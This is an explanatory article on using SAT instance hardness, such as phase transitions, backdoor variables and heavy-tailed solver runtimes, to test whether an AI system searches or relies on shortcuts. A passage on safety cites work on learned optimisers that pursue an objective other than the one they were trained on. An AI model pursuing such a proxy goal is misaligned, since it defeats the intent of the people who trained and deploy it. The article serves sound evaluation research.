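# Using instance hardness to test whether an AI system searches or relies on learned shortcuts

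## What is the difference between searching for an answer and using a shortcut?

An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as one formula or one puzzle board, and its hardness is the amount of work a stated class of methods needs to solve it. Instance hardness interests researchers who test AI systems because they can't tell from a correct answer how the system found it. The system may have searched, trying possibilities until one worked, or it may have used a shortcut, relying on a surface feature of the question that usually goes with the right answer. The two methods mostly give the same answers on easy instances but might give different ones on hard instances.

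Most of the theory concerns Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can take true/false values that make the whole formula true. Planning, scheduling and circuit testing problems all translate into SAT, and computer scientists have studied for decades which formulas are hard and why.

### Search on a small formula

A literal is a variable or its negation (¬a means "not a"). A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so one true literal satisfies it. The formula joins its clauses with "and", so an assignment of values has to satisfy every clause. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents such formulas as restaurant orders. Each diner is a clause, satisfied if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike, and the order has to satisfy every diner.

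Here is a formula with four variables and six clauses:

- ¬a ∨ b
- ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c
- ¬a ∨ d
- ¬b ∨ ¬c
- b ∨ ¬d
- c ∨ ¬d

Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, and three of them satisfy this formula. Going through all sixteen would be no trouble. A hundred variables allow about 10³⁰, so a practical method has to throw out many assignments at a time. Search, in the sense used from here on, is computation that tries candidate choices, tests their consequences and abandons those that fail. The classic example is the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland procedure of 1962, or DPLL, which goes through the formula like this:

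1. No clause forces anything yet, so the solver chooses a variable and a value, say a = true.
2. It propagates. The literal ¬a is now false, which leaves only b in the clause ¬a ∨ b, so b must be true. The clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c then forces c to be true, and ¬a ∨ d forces d. None of these steps is a guess: a clause with a single open literal leaves no alternative.
3. It meets a conflict. Both literals of ¬b ∨ ¬c are false, so no assignment with a = true can work.
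4. It backtracks, withdrawing a = true and everything that followed from it, and sets a = false. That satisfies all three clauses that contain ¬a.
5. It chooses b = true. Now ¬b ∨ ¬c forces c to be false, c ∨ ¬d forces d to be false, and every clause holds.

The run involved two free choices, which solver writers call decisions, and one conflict. The solver cost consists of counts like these for a named solver on a given instance.

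Modern solvers extend DPLL with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After each conflict, the solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination, to avoid repeating the same failure in another part of the search tree. It can then backtrack several choices at once, past those that had no part in the conflict.

### A valid saving and an invalid one

There was a quicker way to solve that formula. The variable a appears in it only as ¬a, so setting a to false satisfies three clauses and doesn't affect the others. In the remaining three clauses, d appears only as ¬d, so it can be set to false for the same reason. Setting b to false then satisfies the one remaining clause, ¬b ∨ ¬c. The solver finds a solution without making any decisions or reaching a conflict. This method, called the pure literal rule, is an example of sound structure use, which means saving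 work by using a property of the instance that makes the faster method logically valid.

Shortcuts can save many steps relative to the size of the problem. Graz University of Technology's *Lecture Notes for Logic and Computability* (2022) compare three versions of DPLL on one three-variable formula. Plain backtracking takes nine steps, backtracking with propagation takes seven, and adding the pure literal rule reduces that to three, with no decisions. Because the number of steps depends on the method, it makes little sense to call an instance hard without naming the methods. Some families of formulas also have valid fast methods. If every clause has two literals, an algorithm that follows chains of implications can decide whether the formula is satisfiable in time proportional to its length. Other formulas have a backdoor, a set of variables whose values, once assigned, leave a formula a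 fast method can solve.

Now suppose a system has seen thousands of formulas, and those with few clauses per variable were nearly always satisfiable. Our formula has six clauses on four variables, a ratio of 1.5, so the system correctly answers "satisfiable". Changing one sign, so that ¬a ∨ d becomes a ∨ d, makes the formula unsatisfiable. Setting a to true still forces b and c, which violates ¬b ∨ ¬c. Setting a to false now forces d, which forces b and c and violates the same clause. The new formula has the same number of clauses, of the same lengths, over the same variables, so a system that goes by the ratio will again answer "satisfiable". The pure literal rule does not lead to this mistake, because a now appears with both signs and the rule no longer applies, so a solver has to search.

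Two nearly identical instances with opposite answers, like these, form a matched pair. A shortcut is a rule that predicts answers from features correlated with them in the test set but fails once that correlation breaks. The ratio of clauses to variables is a natural shortcut to learn because large random formulas with three literals per clause switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable near a ratio of 4.27, so the ratio predicts the answer well for such formulas when it is far from that value.

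The general problem was known before it was studied in logic. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed. It had learned to classify by position and ignored shape. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels all give correct answers on pictures from the original source, so testing on more of those pictures would not have shown which one the network used.

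Real systems can combine search with learned shortcuts. DPLL, for example, is correct whichever variable it picks next, so it can use a learned guess to pick one. A bad guess then slows the search, but it would give a wrong result if the system used it as the final answer. A system may therefore react to surface features and still be searching.

### Why some answers are easier to check than others

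A verdict is an answer without evidence, such as "satisfiable" on its own. A certificate is evidence that a machine can check, such as a satisfying assignment, a valid plan, or a proof of unsatisfiability. To check an assignment, the machine reads through the clauses once and confirms that each contains a true literal.

Complexity theory sorts problems partly by this difference. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, Basu and Sabin (2026) use Sudoku as an everyday example, because filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. SAT is NP-complete,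 so every problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently, and a fast method for all of SAT would give a fast method for all of NP.

The class coNP is the reverse, with a short certificate for every "no." "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs there, because a single satisfying assignment refutes it. A "yes" is much harder to certify, since it is a claim about all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables, but it can be supported by a proof. In the proof system called resolution, a clause containing x and a clause containing ¬x combine into one clause with all their other literals, and the proof is complete when it reaches a clause with no literals. Six such steps are enough for the unsatisfiable twin above. Solvers can produce these proofs with little extra work, because, as Buss (2021) points out in *Proof Complexity*, a CDCL solver that finds a formula unsatisfiable has mostly found a resolution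 proof along the way. However, no known proof system has a polynomial-length proof for every unsatisfiable formula, and none exists if NP and coNP are different.

PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, so it includes both NP and coNP. Some sliding-block puzzles, generalized to boards of any size, are as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Their shortest solutions can take exponentially many moves, which makes even writing down the certificate infeasible.

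Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. Whether NP differs from coNP was therefore open too, since a proof that they differ would also show that P and NP differ.

All of these classes describe the worst case, which can easily mislead a test designer. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) describes theorists who conjecture that SAT needs roughly 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, and practitioners who routinely solve industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables. Both are right. Some formulas with a few hundred variables defeat every solver, while the underlying industrial problems are easy, although no one has a good theory of why they stay easy after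 translation into SAT. Fortnow now teaches NP-completeness as the point where one starts trying other approaches, according to Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025). A tester therefore learns almost nothing from the claim that a model solves NP-complete problems without knowing which instances it solved.

### The inference from hard instances

The argument for this kind of testing is that shortcuts work only on easy instances, where some cue goes with the answer, so continued success on hard instances is evidence of search. In a similar argument, Hazra and colleagues concluded that language models struggle "when statistical shortcuts are unavailable". They had tested the models on random formulas with many different ratios of clauses to variables, and accuracy fell at the ratios where solvers need the most computation.

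That conclusion is based on failure on hard instances, which is weak evidence here. A system that searches with a limited budget will also do well on easy formulas and badly on hard ones, because the search tree outgrows the budget. A person running DPLL with pencil and paper would show the same pattern. Success on hard instances is more difficult to explain by a shortcut.

When a system solves instances on which all known valid shortcuts fail, search is in practice the more likely explanation, but the system might instead be using a valid fast method that nobody has thought of. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that fast algorithms need not do "any searching at all". He gives a mock algorithm for deciding whether a network contains a large group of mutual friends, which computes certain numbers from the table of connections (its eigenvalues)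 and checks whether two of them are a particular distance apart. This algorithm doesn't work, but no one can prove that nothing like it does.

The inference also needs three premises:

1. The hard instances offer no cues to the answer.
2. They are hard for the system under test, and not only for the solver that graded them.
3. Guessing cannot earn the score.

Cues are hard to remove. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, on logic problems simple enough that some setting of its parameters would solve them all. BERT scored almost perfectly on problems sampled the same way as its training data, but failed on problems sampled differently from the same space. It had learned statistical features inherent in logic problems, and the researchers found it infeasible to remove them all at once. A poorly designed generator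 adds more cues, for instance by building each satisfiable formula around a solution chosen in advance.

An instance's position on a solver's hardness curve doesn't determine how hard it is for the system being tested. The formulas that Hazra and colleagues used had at most ten variables, and so at most 1,024 assignments. Those near the critical ratio are hard compared with other ten-variable formulas, but a solver still solves them instantly. A language model might also fail on a long formula merely because of its length, even at a ratio where any solver would solve it easily.

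Random guessing gets about half the verdicts right on a balanced test, and always giving the more common answer does better than that on an unbalanced one. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that some high-scoring models tended to call every formula satisfiable. Guessing is less likely to succeed when the system must give a satisfying assignment. A random assignment satisfies the six-clause formula above with probability 3/16, and a formula with twenty variables and one solution with probability below one in a million. This requirement guards against guessing only on satisfiable formulas, because a system can still answer "unsatisfiable" without having to prove it.

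### Why AI safety researchers care

A safety evaluation measures what a system can do, and shortcuts can make that measurement too high or too low. If a system gets its score by relying on cues, the test overstates its capability. Zhang, Chen and Chen describe a case from software security in which StarCoder2, an older code model, looked for vulnerabilities in programs. Its F1 score, which combines how many flaws a detector finds with how many of its alarms are genuine, fell from 0.68 to 0.03 when researchers moved to a more accurate dataset. Anyone relying on it to guard a codebase would have had almost no protection. A test made of easy items can also miss a capability, because a system that plans ten steps ahead and one that reacts to cues both get full marks.

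The distinction is also of theoretical interest. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. The paper warns that training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with an objective other than the one it was trained on. For example, an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek out red things, and in a maze with blue doors it would skilfully pursue the wrong target.

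On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, which can differ between two systems that give identical answers. A test based only on answers can therefore give only indirect evidence, however hard its instances are. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search is enough to make a system pursue a coherent objective, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

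## Where are the hard satisfiability problems?

Researchers who need hard formulas often generate them at random. In the standard model, random 3-SAT, they fix the number of variables n and the number of clauses m, then build each clause by picking three different variables at random and negating each one with probability 1/2. Random k-SAT works the same way with k literals per clause. Whether a large random formula has a solution depends almost entirely on its clause density, α = m/n.

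### The easy-hard-easy pattern

Hazra and colleagues credit Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) with observing that random formulas switch abruptly from satisfiable to unsatisfiable as their density rises. In 1992, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque studied which random formulas are easy and which are hard. In 1996, Crawford and Auton measured the crossover point, the density at which half of the formulas are satisfiable.

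Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pattern on formulas with 75 variables, using the CDCL solver MiniSat. The median number of decisions was low at low densities, peaked near α = 4.26, and then fell. Over the same range, the share of satisfiable formulas dropped from nearly all to nearly none.

The usual explanation is that a formula with few clauses has many solutions, so most early choices still lead to one and the solver seldom backtracks. In a formula with very many clauses, a few choices force the values of other variables and soon produce a conflict, so every branch of the search is short. Near the crossover, there are so many clauses that a guess is unlikely to succeed, but too few for a bad guess to lead quickly to a conflict. One wrong choice near the start can then force the solver to search an enormous subtree.

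Random 2-SAT also switches sharply from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable, at α = 1, yet 2-SAT is easy at every density. A sharp switch alone therefore doesn't make formulas hard.

### What is proved about the threshold, and what is estimated

A short calculation shows that there must be a switch somewhere below 5.2. Take any fixed assignment. It violates a random three-literal clause only if all three literals come out false, which has probability 1/8, so it satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so

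expected number of solutions = 2ⁿ (7/8)^m = (2 × (7/8)^α)ⁿ.

When the expression in brackets is below 1, the expected number of solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows. This happens for α above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The probability that a formula has at least one solution can't exceed this number, so almost all large formulas above that density are unsatisfiable.

The real threshold is lower, because a few formulas with very many solutions can keep the average high even when almost all formulas have none. A random formula with 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses almost certainly has no solution, but the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰. The average would be the same if one formula in a million had 10⁴⁶ solutions and the rest had none.

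Physicists got a much better estimate from the cavity method, a technique for disordered materials that calculates how a large random system responds to one added element. It puts the 3-SAT threshold at about 4.267. Proving that a fixed threshold exists took longer. Friedgut showed in 1999 that the drop from satisfiable to unsatisfiable gets steeper as n grows, but did not rule out that its location keeps shifting with n. Carenini (2026) tightened the bound on the width of the drop for the first time in more than twenty-five years, then proved that the location settles at a fixed density for every k of 3 or more. An internal OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterwards, and Gamarnik (2026) rewrote it for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

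Neither proof gives the threshold's value. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, lists upper bounds that fall from 5.191, given by the counting argument above, through 4.506 and 4.4898 to his own 4.268. A month later Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, lowered the bound to 4.26678, the physicists' value. The best lower bound Vorobyev gives is only 3.52, which comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions. So large formulas above 4.267 have been proved to be almost always unsatisfiable, while the claim that those just below it are almost always satisfiable is still a well-supported prediction.

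Ding, Sly and Sun proved that the prediction is exact, but only for clauses longer than some unspecified length. Half of their argument, as written, requires at least 3,269 literals per clause. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) has since identified the threshold for every clause length k ≥ 3, using a more complicated expression. It is still unknown whether the simpler prediction always agrees with that expression. Panchenko also proved that every assignment to a formula above the threshold violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses, so these formulas don't narrowly miss being satisfiable.

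Each extra literal per clause roughly doubles the threshold, because a clause of k literals rules out only one assignment in 2^k. The predicted threshold is about 9.93 for 4-SAT and 708.9 for 10-SAT. The counting argument's bound also gets tighter as clauses get longer. If the predictions are right, it is 22% too high for 3-SAT, 8% for 4-SAT and less than 0.1% for 10-SAT.

### Small formulas at the threshold

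The threshold describes formulas with n going to infinity, and tests of language models use small ones, like those of Hazra and colleagues with at most ten variables. A formula with ten variables and 43 clauses has a density of 4.3, which sounds as hard as random 3-SAT gets. It has 3.3 expected solutions among 1,024 assignments, and a program that tries every assignment needs at most 44,032 clause checks. The same density means something quite different for larger n:

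| Variables | Clauses | Assignments | Expected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 1,024 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 213 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 500 |
| 100 | 427 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 220,000 |
| 200 | 853 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Trying every assignment is already impractical at 50 variables, though a CDCL solver can go well beyond that.

With few variables, the share of satisfiable formulas declines gradually over a wide range of densities, and the crossover point may not be at 4.267. Zhang and colleagues note that it drifts towards that value as the number of variables grows, and that the direction of the drift depends on the generator and on whether the crossover is defined as the 50% point or as the point where solving takes the most computation. The proved bounds on the width of the transition don't help at these sizes. A tester working with 20 or 50 variables therefore has to generate a large sample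 of formulas and run a solver on it to find the crossover.

### How the solutions are arranged

The counting argument ignores where the solutions are relative to each other, which matters a great deal to algorithms. Adding a random clause to a satisfiable 3-SAT formula removes every solution only if each of the clause's three variables has the same value in all of them, and that value makes its literal false. Variables with the same value in every solution form the formula's backbone. If f of the n variables are in the backbone, Gamarnik gives the probability that the next k-variable clause makes the formula unsatisfiable as (f/2n)^k. For 3-SAT, that is 1/64 when half the variables are in the backbone and zero when none are.

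Physicists describe the arrangement of solutions as going through a series of transitions as the density rises towards the threshold. At low density, most solutions belong to one connected region, where small changes lead from one solution to another. At the clustering transition, this region breaks up into exponentially many separate clusters. Beyond the condensation transition, a much smaller number of clusters holds most of the solutions. In a frozen cluster, many variables have the same value in every solution, although they may have a different value in another cluster.

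Clusters and frozen variables are a problem for any algorithm that sets a variable by looking at the clauses near it. The right value for a frozen variable depends on the values of variables far away in the formula. If the algorithm picks the wrong value, it may have to change many other variables together to recover, and each small step on the way violates more clauses.

Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that the clustering and condensation transitions coincide in 3-SAT, where the solutions probably form clusters within clusters. In 4-SAT the two transitions are separate, and a single level of clusters describes the solutions well. Skenderi and colleagues connect this difference to algorithm performance. Existing methods find solutions quite near the threshold in 3-SAT, but getting close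 to it in 4-SAT seems out of reach.

They estimated the highest density at which each method still works by plotting its success rate against density for formulas of different sizes and finding where the curves cross. Focused Metropolis search, a local search that works on violated clauses, reached a density of 4.2 in 3-SAT and 9.8 in 4-SAT. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, reached 4.1 and 9.5. Survey propagation, which grew out of the cavity method and fixes one variable at a time, reached 4.2 and 9.7.

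These numbers show little contrast between 3-SAT and 4-SAT. Focused Metropolis search stops about 1.6% short of the threshold in 3-SAT and 1.3% short in 4-SAT, a difference that is meaningless at two significant digits. On formulas of up to 256 variables, simulated annealing solved 98.75% of the satisfiable 3-SAT instances and 82.61% of the 4-SAT ones, but more of the 4-SAT formulas were close to their threshold, because the 4-SAT test set covered densities from 8 to 10 and the 3-SAT set covered densities from 3 to 5.

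The gap is much clearer for long clauses. He, Li and Yang (2026), in *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions*, compare the satisfiability threshold, which is close to 2^k ln 2, with the highest density at which an efficient search algorithm by Coja-Oghlan works, about 2^k ln k / k. Going by these leading terms, at k = 100 the algorithm works only up to about 7% of the threshold. Between that density and the threshold, almost every formula has a solution, but nobody knows how to find one efficiently. The algorithm's limit also matches the density where well-separated clusters of solutions and frozen variables appear.

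### The overlap gap property

Part of this barrier is proven. The overlap of two assignments is the share of variables on which they agree. A random problem has the overlap gap property if any two solutions agree either on nearly all the variables or on far fewer, with nothing in between. Proofs use versions of this property that also cover solutions to two slightly different formulas, or several solutions at a time.

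The overlap gap property rules out stable algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the input changes a little. If a stable algorithm could solve these formulas, we could run it on one formula, then replace the clauses one by one, rerunning it each time, until the whole formula was new. The first answer has an overlap of 1 with itself, while the last answer, to an unrelated formula, agrees with the first on only about half the variables. Because each replacement changes the answer only slightly, some answer along the way must have an overlap with the first that falls inside the gap, where there are no solutions. Kızıldağ (2025) showed in *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* that one version of the property appears abruptly in random k-SAT, at a density he located exactly.

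The argument does not apply to unstable algorithms. Changing one clause can send a backtracking solver into a different part of the search tree and to a completely different solution. Random systems of parity equations also have an overlap gap, yet Gaussian elimination uses their algebra to solve them in polynomial time. He and colleagues therefore describe it as an open conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind succeeds much above the clustering density when k is large.

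Worst-case theory used to offer a more general guarantee. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in n, the number of variables, on some formulas. Two papers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, refuted it in October 2026. Their algorithms have no practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved the Anthropic method and estimated that it would overtake the best older ones on general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, regard a weaker hypothesis as still plausible, which is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The peak in solver running time has not moved, but a tester should base claims about hardness on measured running times and not on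 the old hypothesis.

### Using the threshold in a test

A system that relies only on clause density can do no better than give the more common verdict at each density. If a share p of the formulas at a given density is satisfiable, its accuracy there is at most p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. That is almost 100% at very low and very high densities and 50% at the crossover, where solvers need the most steps. The shortcut can therefore produce an easy-hard-easy curve in accuracy without any search. To distinguish the shortcut from search, the tester has to compare formulas of the same size and density that take solvers different numbers of steps.

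The problem is worse when most formulas in a test set have the same answer. In the 4-SAT test set of Skenderi and colleagues, at least one algorithm found a solution to 19,806 of the 21,000 formulas, so always answering "satisfiable" would have been right at least 94% of the time. The imbalance did no harm there because the task was to produce an assignment. Discarding formulas until the answers balance is practical only near the crossover. For random 3-SAT with 100 variables and 600 clauses, the expected number of solutions is 0.00002, so finding one satisfiable formula would require generating at least 49,000 formulas on average.

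Size also involves a trade-off when the system under test has to read the formula as text, because length alone can make a language model fail. Fifty variables are enough to rule out brute force, but a 3-SAT formula with that many variables needs about 213 clauses, or 640 literals, to reach the threshold. A 4-SAT formula with the same number of variables needs nearly 500 clauses and 2,000 literals to reach its threshold.

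## Why do formulas of the same size and density differ in hardness?

A solver can take fifty times as many steps on one formula as on another with almost the same number of variables and clauses. Part of the difference comes from how many variables the solver has to set before the rest follow easily. For unsatisfiable formulas, the length of the shortest proof matters too. Formulas with the same clause density can differ in both properties, so a tester can use them to vary the amount of search while keeping density, the most obvious cue, constant.

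### Backdoors

The satisfiable formula that illustrated DPLL has the clauses ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c, ¬a ∨ d, ¬b ∨ ¬c, b ∨ ¬d and c ∨ ¬d. A solver that assigns b first never reaches a conflict. If b is true, propagation makes c false and then a and d false, and every clause holds. If b is false, propagation makes a and d false, and every clause holds whatever the value of c. The variable b is therefore a backdoor of size one.

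Williams, Gomes and Selman introduced the idea in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (2003) to explain why solvers cope so well with large practical formulas. Their definition starts from a sub-solver, a polynomial-time program that either settles a formula correctly or gives up. Propagation can serve as one. So can the fast algorithm for 2-SAT, which gives up on any formula with a longer clause. They define two kinds of backdoor:

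- **Weak backdoor:** a set of variables for which at least one choice of values leaves a formula that the sub-solver can satisfy.
- **Strong backdoor:** a set of variables for which every choice of values leaves a formula that the sub-solver can settle, whether the answer is satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

Only satisfiable formulas have weak backdoors. The variable b is a strong backdoor for propagation in the formula above and in its unsatisfiable twin, where both values of b lead to a conflict. The variable a is not one in the satisfiable formula, because setting it to false leaves three clauses with two unassigned literals each and nothing to propagate. It is a strong backdoor if the sub-solver is the 2-SAT algorithm, so whether a variable is a backdoor depends on the method used, as hardness does.

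Williams and colleagues measured backdoors in five satisfiable formulas from practical problems:

| Formula | Variables | Backdoor | Share of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistics.d (delivery planning) | 6,783 | 12 | 0.18% |
| 3bitadd_32 (circuit design) | 8,704 | 53 | 0.61% |
| pipe_01 | 7,736 | 23 | 0.30% |
| qg_30_1 | 1,235 | 14 | 1.13% |
| qg_35_1 | 1,597 | 15 | 0.94% |

They got these numbers by running a randomized solver, Satz-rand, and recording the fewest variables it had set when its simplification step could solve the rest of the formula. All five are weak backdoors, and smaller ones may exist. Li (2009), in *Backdoors in Satisfiability Problems*, often found smaller ones with a stronger sub-solver, which propagates first and then checks whether the remaining formula belongs to a class with a fast algorithm. In large industrial formulas from a 2008 solver competition, Li's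 backdoors contained hundreds of variables, still a small share of all the variables.

### The cost of finding a backdoor

Suppose a formula with 100 variables has a strong backdoor of five. A solver given those five variables has to try 2⁵ = 32 combinations of values, and the sub-solver settles each one. A solver given only the backdoor's size may have to try 32 combinations for each of the 75,287,520 possible sets of five, or about 2.4 billion cases. That is far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ assignments to the whole formula, but about 75 million times as many as when the five variables are given. For logistics.d, the counts are 4,096 cases when the backdoor is given and about 8 × 10⁴⁰ when only its size is.

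Williams and colleagues proved that even this blind enumeration is faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments if the backdoor contains less than about 23% of the variables. Drawing random sets somewhat larger than the backdoor is faster still, because a larger set is much more likely to contain all of it. A good heuristic for choosing variables helps most. If a solver picks a backdoor variable half the time and gives it the right value half the time, it gets all five right in a row with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about a thousand short attempts should be enough. Real solvers do something similar without explicitly looking for backdoors, since they choose the variables that simplify the formula most.

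Finding a small backdoor is intractable in general if P and NP differ, but some special cases are easier. *Backbones and Backdoors in Satisfiability* (Kilby, Slaney and colleagues, 2005) cites a result by Nishimura, Ragde and Szeider that a program can efficiently find strong backdoors to 2-SAT, but not weak ones, when their size has a fixed limit. A strong backdoor must contain at least one variable from every three-literal clause, because otherwise the clause could stay too long for the 2-SAT algorithm. The program can therefore pick such a clause, try each of its three variables in turn, and repeat. For a backdoor of five variables in a formula with 100, this creates at most 3⁵ = 243 branches, whereas checking every set of five would mean checking about 75 million sets.

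This kind of backdoor is huge in random formulas because it must include at least one variable from every clause. A counting argument like the one for the satisfiability threshold shows that in a large random 3-SAT formula with density 4.26, the backdoor must include more than 46% of the variables. Allowing propagation gives much smaller backdoors, but there is no similarly simple rule for finding them.

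Knowing which variables form the backdoor may not be enough either. Under a weak assumption from complexity theory, *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) constructs formulas whose backdoors are easy to find but hard to assign the right values to. Trying every combination takes at most 32 trials for the five-variable backdoor in the example, but a backdoor of fifty variables has about 10¹⁵ combinations.

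### Heavy tails and restarts

A solver's running time on a single formula can vary enormously because so much depends on choosing the right variables early. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) measured this variation in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They made backtracking solvers break ties between equally good variables at random, then ran them up to 10,000 times on the same instance. One task was to complete a partly filled 11 × 11 grid so that no symbol repeats in a row or column. Half the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still going after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

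These distributions have heavy tails. The probability that a run takes more than x backtracks falls roughly as

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−s),

where C and s are constants. For a normal distribution, this probability would fall off much faster. On logistics.d with the solver Satz, Gomes and colleagues estimated s at 0.36, so letting a run go on ten times longer reduces the share of unfinished runs by a factor of only 2.3. When s is below 1, the mean of such a distribution is infinite. A real search tree is finite, so the true mean is finite as well, but the average over a sample of runs keeps jumping about as more runs come in.

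Gomes and colleagues attribute the pattern to critical variables, whose values largely determine the others. A run is very short if it happens to set these variables first, but a bad early choice can lead it to spend exponential time trying different values for variables that don't matter, in a part of the search tree with no solutions. Williams and colleagues later formalized sets of critical variables as backdoors and proved that small backdoors produce heavy-tailed run times when the solver's heuristic finds backdoor variables with a constant probability.

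The remedy is to give up early and start again with new random choices. On logistics.d, a run limited to 16 backtracks succeeds with probability of about 0.009. But 5,000 backtracks allow 312 such runs, and the probability that they all fail is 0.991³¹², or about 6%. The measured failure rate was around 5%. Without restarts, about 70% of runs had still not found a solution after 100,000 backtracks. Restarting reduced the average solution time from 108 minutes for the original solver to 95 seconds. The cutoff matters a lot, because a limit of 250 backtracks required seven times as much search on average as a limit of 16.

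Restarts remove the heavy tail because the runs are independent. If one run fails with probability q, r runs all fail with probability q^r, which shrinks exponentially as r grows. Wörz and Lorenz proved in 2021 that restarts are useful for all algorithms with long-tailed running times.

Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails in running time on unsolvable instances, where a solver can't get lucky in the same way because it has to rule out every branch. On satisfiable formulas, a single run may make an easy formula look hard, so it is safer to run the solver with many random seeds and use the median. Drawing many answers from a language model can work like restarting a solver, if the attempts differ and the tester checks each assignment. A model's success rate over a hundred attempts should therefore correlate with a solver's running time over many restarts, not with the length of a single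 long run.

### Backbones and measured hardness

The backbone, the set of variables that take the same value in every solution, is another candidate explanation for hardness. A large backbone gives a solver many chances to set a variable wrongly. A backbone and a backdoor can have no variables in common, though they are easy to confuse. In the four-variable formula, a and d are false in all three solutions, so they form the backbone. The smallest backdoors for propagation are b alone and c alone, and each of these variables is true in some solutions and false in others.

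Kilby and colleagues tested both explanations on random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold. All formulas in a group had the same number of variables and clauses, for example 50 and 218, so neither size nor density could account for differences within the group. They measured hardness as the logarithm of the number of search nodes Satz needed and correlated it with the size of the smallest strong backdoor and of the backbone:

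| Formulas | Correlation with strong backdoor size | Correlation with backbone size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 variables, satisfiable | 0.71 | −0.88 |
| 50 variables, satisfiable | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| 50 variables, unsatisfiable | 0.74 | not measured |
| 100 variables, satisfiable | not measured | 0.25 |
| 225 variables, satisfiable | not measured | 0.48 |

Formulas with larger strong backdoors were harder, but the relationship was much weaker for satisfiable formulas with 50 variables. The exhaustive search for strong backdoors stopped at sets of three variables. Assuming a size of four for the formulas where it found none raises the first two correlations to 0.78 and 0.46, which correspond to 61% and 21% of the variation in hardness. The size of the smallest weak backdoor had almost no correlation with hardness in formulas with 100 or more variables. A weak backdoor guarantees only that some setting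 of its variables makes the rest of the formula easy to solve, and a solver may try many other settings first.

The correlation between backbone size and hardness changed from strongly negative in tiny formulas to moderately positive in larger ones. Satz solved 275 of the 1,000 formulas with 20 variables before it began to search, so a large backbone at that size may mean that simplification fixes most of the formula. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a relationship found at 20 variables holds at 200.

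Kilby and colleagues conclude that backbones and backdoors overlap very little. Their results for weak backdoors support this. In formulas with 100 variables, the backbone contained 53.6 literals on average, but only 2.7 of the 10.2 literals that appeared in a smallest weak backdoor were among them. Their results for strong backdoors support it less well. Among the 50-variable formulas with a strong backdoor of at most three variables, 13.0 of the 16.4 variables that appeared in a smallest strong backdoor also belonged to the backbone. This overlap is slightly less than chance would produce, since the backbone contained 87% of all variables in those formulas.

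Backbones are also hard to find. Kilby and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time procedure can always return even one correct backbone literal when one exists. With such a procedure, a solver could repeatedly get a literal, make it true and simplify the formula. Whenever the backbone was empty, the solver could set any variable either way. It would therefore solve any satisfiable formula in polynomial time.

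### Proof length

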